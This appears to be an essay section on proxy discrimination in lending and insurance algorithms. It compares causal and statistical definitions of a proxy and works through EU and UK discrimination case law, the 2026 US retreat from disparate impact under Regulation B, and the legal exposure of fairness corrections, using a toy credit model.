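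Zanna and colleagues worry that causal findings lose their qualifications after the analysis. A researcher may find that one algorithm, with one set of variables, gives no path from race to income, and a compliance department may later take this to mean that race does not affect income. They call the weight that institutions give to such conclusions "causal authority", and think it should match the evidence. They propose that each causal claim come with a "Causal Card", which lists its assumptions and omissions and classes it as stable, sensitive to assumptions, or unresolved. They have not tested whether decision-makers would read the cards or act on them.

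The worry seems justified for a lender that reports a proxy effect of zero, because that number is correct only if the graph and β are correct. The lender would be more honest if it reported that the effect lies between −0.56 and 0.56, provided the hidden correlation ρ is no stronger than 0.2. But the limit of 0.2 is also a guess. Fawkes and colleagues warn that sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions creates a false sense of security, and advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible. If the lender starts with no limit on ρ, its data are compatible with any value of β.

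## Which variables count as proxies in research and in law

A lender with a perfect causal graph would still have to decide which variables in it are proxies. Kilbertus and colleagues let the analyst label any descendant of the protected attribute (A) a proxy. Other researchers give the analyst less choice and disagree with one another about ordinary cases. Courts and regulators apply their own tests, which affect whether a lender may use neighbourhood (P) and possibly whether it may correct for neighbourhood's effect.

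### Rival definitions

Tschantz breaks the definitions into parts. The most important are *capacity* (how well a variable reveals the protected attribute), *use* (whether the model's output depends on the variable) and *impact* (whether the output is associated with the protected attribute).

The simplest definition requires only the capacity to predict race, so any variable correlated with race is a proxy for it. But nearly everything in a credit file is somewhat correlated with race, and Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing". Whether a feature counts as a proxy also depends on the population examined. A feature might be uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. It can also depend on the other features available. The language a family speaks at home is a much better predictor of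 whether they are immigrants when combined with the country they live in.

Anupam Datta and colleagues count a variable as a proxy for a protected attribute only if each predicts the other. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a member's sex and locker room predict each other. A member's locker number predicts their sex, but their sex doesn't predict the number, so the number is not a proxy. A model could still compute a proxy from the number, so Datta and colleagues look for proxies among the values a model computes internally. They also require the proxy to directly influence the model's output.

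The numerical model contains a quantity of this kind. The predictor without race, 2X + 0.5P, equals X + (X + 0.5P), and the bracketed part is three times the lender's best estimate of A. The bracketed part could count as a proxy under a relaxed version of Datta and colleagues' definition, which allows imperfect prediction.

The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz consider a variable a proxy if its predictive power comes from its link with the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a health insurer that uses membership of a support group for Huntington's disease. Membership predicts medical costs because members tend to have the mutation that causes the disease.

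By this standard, credit history (X) is also partly a proxy, because adding race to the lender's model reduces credit history's weight from 2 to 1 and neighbourhood's from 0.5 to 0. The predictor 2.75(X − 0.5P) has no proxy effect under the interventional definition, but it would still fail this standard because 1.5 of the 2.75 comes from inferring race.

### The sickle-cell gene and shared causes

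Tschantz tests the correlation definition on a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia from a genetic test. The gene variant is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the test result has some capacity to reveal race. The model uses the result, and its predictions differ by race because rates of the disease do. Capacity, use and impact are all present, but it would be odd to call the gene a proxy for race when it causes the disease.

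Prince and Schwarcz's definition gives the more sensible answer that the gene is not a proxy, because the gene predicts the disease equally well among people of the same race. Datta and colleagues' definition also mostly excludes it, because most people of any race do not carry the variant, which makes race a poor guide to who does. Under the descendant rule, the gene is not a proxy if ancestry determines both race and the gene in the graph, because the gene is then not a descendant of race. If the analyst instead draws an arrow from race to the gene, the analyst can still choose not to label the gene a proxy.

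Tschantz also discusses a definition from Kraemer and colleagues, which requires the protected attribute to be more strongly associated with the outcome than the proxy is. This also excludes the gene. In the numerical model, neighbourhood and credit history would both qualify as proxies, because their correlations with repayment are 0.75 and 0.90, compared with 0.95 for race.

The descendant rule works less well when a proxy and the variable it stands in for share a cause. In an example that Tschantz attributes to Walmart, an employer wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and so favours people willing to gather shopping carts. Good health makes people more willing to gather carts and keeps their healthcare costs down, but neither the willingness nor the costs cause the other. Willingness is therefore not a descendant of healthcare costs, so the rule does not count it as a proxy,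 even if the employer chose it purely to screen out unhealthy people.

A variable that shares a cause with a protected trait is not always a proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that uses the vocabulary in application letters to predict qualifications. Suppose education both broadens people's vocabulary and makes them less religious. Vocabulary is then correlated with religion, but it predicts qualifications because of its link to education rather than religion.

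| Variable | Correlation | Two-way prediction | Descendant | Power from the link with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood, in 2X + 0.5P | yes | moderate | yes, if labelled | yes |
| Sickle-cell gene | yes | weak | not if ancestry causes both | no |
| Willingness to gather carts | yes | depends on strength | no | yes |
| Vocabulary | yes | depends on strength | no | no |

The lender's proxy, childhood neighbourhood, may share a cause with race. Parents' race largely determines a child's race and, in a segregated city, affects where the child grows up. An analyst who added parents' race to the graph might draw arrows from it to the applicant's race and to childhood neighbourhood, and delete the arrow between those two. Childhood neighbourhood would then no longer be a descendant of the applicant's race, but its effect on the prediction would be the same.

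Chockler and Halpern make this objection in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (2022), using religion as the example. Parents' religion is an excellent proxy for a person's own religion, but it is one of its causes. They propose that a regulator treat every ancestor of a sensitive variable as sensitive too. This works well for religion, but in the shopping-cart case it would make good health sensitive, along with everything that depends on it.

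Their other objection concerns the graph of the bank's own software. Suppose the software uses social media to determine which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. This depends on the applicant's religion, but the software's graph treats it as a raw input with no causes, so changing the religion variable changes nothing. The software's developers may not know that it uses this information.

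Chockler and Halpern would have a bank disclose its inputs to a regulator, which would check whether any combination of them reveals a sensitive attribute. The bank could ask for exceptions, called allowed variables, if it showed a business need for them. The remaining inputs would have to reveal almost nothing about the attribute on their own and add almost nothing to what the allowed variables already reveal. The second condition catches inputs that reveal the attribute only in combination with an allowed variable.

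This makes correlation the test again, and the regulator decides the exceptions. Neighbourhood would fail that test because it accounts for half the variance in race. The sickle-cell gene would also fail unless the regulator allowed it.

Adding impact to a definition isn't enough either, because a proxy can be present without being responsible for the impact. Tschantz suggests removing the proxy and checking whether the association between the output and the protected attribute falls, but notes that one can do this with or without retraining. In the numerical model, average predictions from 2X + 0.5P rise by 3.5 for each point of A. If the lender gives everyone the same neighbourhood score and keeps the weights, this falls to 3. If it deletes neighbourhood and retrains, this falls only to 3.43, so neighbourhood hardly seems to matter.

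Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct and that "proxy discrimination" names a cluster of concerns. On this view, researchers who try to detect and eliminate proxy discrimination as such must either adopt an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification. This seems too pessimistic about the interventional definition, which measures something definite once someone has chosen P. But the range of concerns is a good reason not to treat a proxy effect of zero as proof that a model is free of proxy discrimination in every sense.

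### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law distinguishes *direct* discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected characteristic, from *indirect* discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend a neutral rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination generally has no such defence, and the claimant does not have to prove intent.

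Under EU law, a decision based on a proxy can count as direct discrimination, the stricter category. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice treated pregnancy as "inextricably linked" to sex, so a decision based on pregnancy was direct sex discrimination. The court later applied the same reasoning to marriage as a proxy for sexual orientation in countries where same-sex couples could not marry.

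The law is less clear about how close the link must be. UK courts require "exact correspondence", meaning everyone the rule disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a council gave pensioners free entry to a swimming pool when the pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, and it didn't matter that other men were unaffected. The EU court has been somewhat more flexible. It held that an employer's ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief may be direct religious discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons.

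Weerts and colleagues think the cases fit a "but for" question. A pregnant woman would not be pregnant but for her sex. They infer that direct discrimination requires a deterministic link, while a statistical link can support only a claim of indirect discrimination. They turn this into a two-part test:

1. **Proxy capacity.** One or more of the model's criteria are inextricably linked to a protected characteristic.
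2. **Proxy use.** The model applies those criteria, with the result that it treats someone less favourably.

For the second part, the criterion must significantly influence the outcome, not just be part of the background. In the UK case *B v A*, an employer dismissed a woman after her relationship with her manager broke down. She argued that she would not have been dismissed if she had been a man, but the tribunal held that the reason was the breakup and that her sex was only part of the circumstances.

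Weerts and colleagues apply the capacity test to the Adult census data. The overall association between sex and the "Relationship" column is only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two of the column's values identify sex almost perfectly. Of the 19,716 people recorded as "Husband", all but one are men, and of the 2,331 recorded as "Wife", all but three are women. These values are almost certainly inextricably linked to sex. All 23 people born in Laos have the same recorded race, but a court would be less likely to accept that link between country of birth and race. The EU court held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

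If country of birth is not enough, a neighbourhood with residents of several races almost certainly isn't either. Using it would be treated as indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify. It is harder to predict how courts will treat combinations of features. Once a former boys' school has female graduates, having attended it is no longer a proxy for sex, but attendance combined with graduation year may be. Weerts and colleagues note that courts have yet to decide how complex a combination they will consider. They also warn that passing their test does not show that a model is lawful.

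Insurance has a more specific rule. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU court ruled against the use of gender in setting premiums. According to *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026), the European Commission's guidelines on the judgment still let insurers use true risk factors that are correlated with gender, but not features that are correlated with gender and have no effect on claims. The rule is close to Prince and Schwarcz's definition, and applying it requires a causal judgement because both kinds of feature can predict claims. As Denuit and colleagues summarise it, the rule also doesn't address weights. A true risk factor can have twice the weight it should because it partly stands in for gender, as credit history does for race in 2X + 0.5P.

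Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), uses a broader definition of a proxy in its guidance for public authorities. *The Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection* (2024) defines proxy data as data that in practice operate as proxies for other attributes. For example, a date of birth reveals a person's age, and a postcode may suggest their ethnicity, with varying accuracy. Under this definition, data count as a proxy if they can indicate another attribute, even if no one uses them that way and there is no causal link. This makes sense for guidance about handling data, since an authority may process sensitive information without basing a decision on it.

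EHRC's *Public Sector Equality Duty* still lists the guidance among its technical guides. The regulator has since turned to targeted job advertising on LinkedIn. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, a notice for a talk by the regulator's AI compliance lead, lists current employer, education and group membership as possible hidden proxies. It presents them as a risk of indirect discrimination, which fits the UK courts' narrow view of direct discrimination.

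### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

US law has a similar pair of concepts. *Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination or explicit classification by a protected trait. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971 and in housing in 2015, but it has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, allows them.

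From 1977, the regulation that implements the Act stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. That changed after an executive order in April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, proposed a new version that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026.

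The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau's main reason is that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, and does not mention the effects of a lender's actions. Opponents replied that the Act's text and purpose, and half a century of official interpretation, support such claims. Many also argued that lenders' growing use of artificial intelligence makes disparate impact more important.

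The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. By then the bureau had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

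Under federal lending law, using neutral criteria "adopted as proxies for protected characteristics" still counts as intentional disparate treatment, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a site on financial regulation. So a lender that picks neighbourhoods to avoid Black applicants breaks the law. On the bureau's reading, a lender probably does not break it if its software gives neighbourhood a weight of 0.5 because it helps to predict repayment, even though the whole weight comes from the link with race. Prince and Schwarcz call the first case intentional proxy discrimination and the second unintentional.

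The second lender may still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law, which the rule does not affect, so a mortgage lender is more exposed than one that makes personal loans. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature has passed a bill to let the state increase enforcement in lending and housing. Colorado and New York have their own approaches to testing insurers.

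Courts may overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to overturn it on October 29, 2026, according to Rouzer's announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

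### Causal tests as evidence

In European cases of direct discrimination, an intervention could help to prove use but not capacity. Weerts and colleagues suggest changing the proxy in one person's input to the model and checking whether the result gets worse, which measures the proxy's direct influence. The total effect that Kilbertus and colleagues use fits the legal question less well. If neighbourhood affected the prediction only through credit history, a court might well treat it as background, as the tribunal treated sex in *B v A*. Neighbourhood would probably fail the capacity test first anyway.

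A causal test is more useful in claims of indirect discrimination or disparate impact. Claimants can usually begin by comparing groups, which requires no causal graph. The dispute then turns to whether the lender can justify its practice, and a causal test can help by showing where the proxy effect comes from. Of the 1.5 in the predictor 2X + 0.5P, only 0.5 matches a real improvement in repayment. A claimant could accept that part as a measure of risk and challenge the other 1.0 as an inference about race.

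The lender would reply that the inference makes its predictions more accurate. Their mean squared error is 4, compared with 10 if the lender averages race out. Several US scholars whom Tschantz cites expect such replies to succeed, because a model that predicts the outcome can almost always pass as a business necessity. But James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich think an employer should have to show that its model's scores explain job performance and are not merely correlated with it. A causal analysis is the natural way to show this, though the other side would dispute its causal graph and its estimate of β.

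Intentional discrimination is the hardest to prove with a causal test, because a proxy effect shows what a model does, while the legal question is why the lender built it that way. But if an internal audit finds that neighbourhood is useful only as a clue to race, and the lender keeps using it, a claimant could argue that the lender has now adopted it as a proxy. Lawrence Alexander and Kevin Cole made a similar point about a school that discovers why its race-neutral admissions policy works.

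This gives lenders a reason not to examine their models closely. Grimmelmann and Westreich warn that a legal test based only on what an employer knows about its model would discourage employers from examining it. Some lenders may already be uneasy. According to the CFPB document, a few commenters on the federal rule asked the bureau to clarify whether lenders may lawfully use proxy analysis and similar statistical techniques to check their own compliance.

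### Legal challenges to corrections

A correction that uses race when making predictions is the easiest to challenge. The predictor X − 0.5P + 3.5A gives different results to people with the same neighbourhood and credit history because of their race. This is direct discrimination under EU law and disparate treatment under US law, and a good motive is generally no defence.

US law has an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders design loans for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. The 2026 rule adds restrictions on programmes run by for-profit lenders. In August 2026, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programmes, according to *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026).

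Using race only in training is more defensible. The predictor 2.75(X − 0.5P) gives two new applicants with the same neighbourhood and credit history the same prediction, whatever their race. Tschantz mentions the idea that training on a sensitive attribute may be acceptable even where classifying people by it is not.

An applicant who lost a loan because of the correction could answer that the lender still considered race in deciding how to treat people. Federal regulators might be sympathetic to this argument. The bureau said it rejected disparate impact partly because the threat of liability may lead lenders to "consider prohibited characteristics in developing policies and procedures", which it believes is contrary to the Act's purposes.

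If its graph is right, the lender can fairly reply that without race in the regression, it would subtract twice as much from applicants in better neighbourhoods. Using race in training therefore protects the applicants most likely to complain. A lender could also avoid the problem by taking β from published research.

Using neighbourhood at prediction raises a separate objection, because the corrected predictor subtracts about 1.4 points for each point of neighbourhood score. If the better neighbourhoods are mostly White, a White applicant could argue that the lender had adopted neighbourhood as a proxy for race, which federal law still forbids. In the EU, the applicant would more likely claim indirect discrimination, and the lender could defend the subtraction as a proportionate way to remove a disadvantage that people did not choose. That defence would be weaker for a feature such as "Husband",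 which corresponds almost exactly to sex.

How the lender chose the correction should matter in either place. The 0.5 in X − 0.5P reflects only the effect of neighbourhood on credit histories, but a lender that regresses out neighbourhood and uses 2(X − P) is adjusting for racial make-up. The cancelled predictor is open to a milder version of this criticism, because much of its multiplier of 2.75 comes from inferring race. The lender could address this by averaging race out as well, though this would reduce accuracy further.
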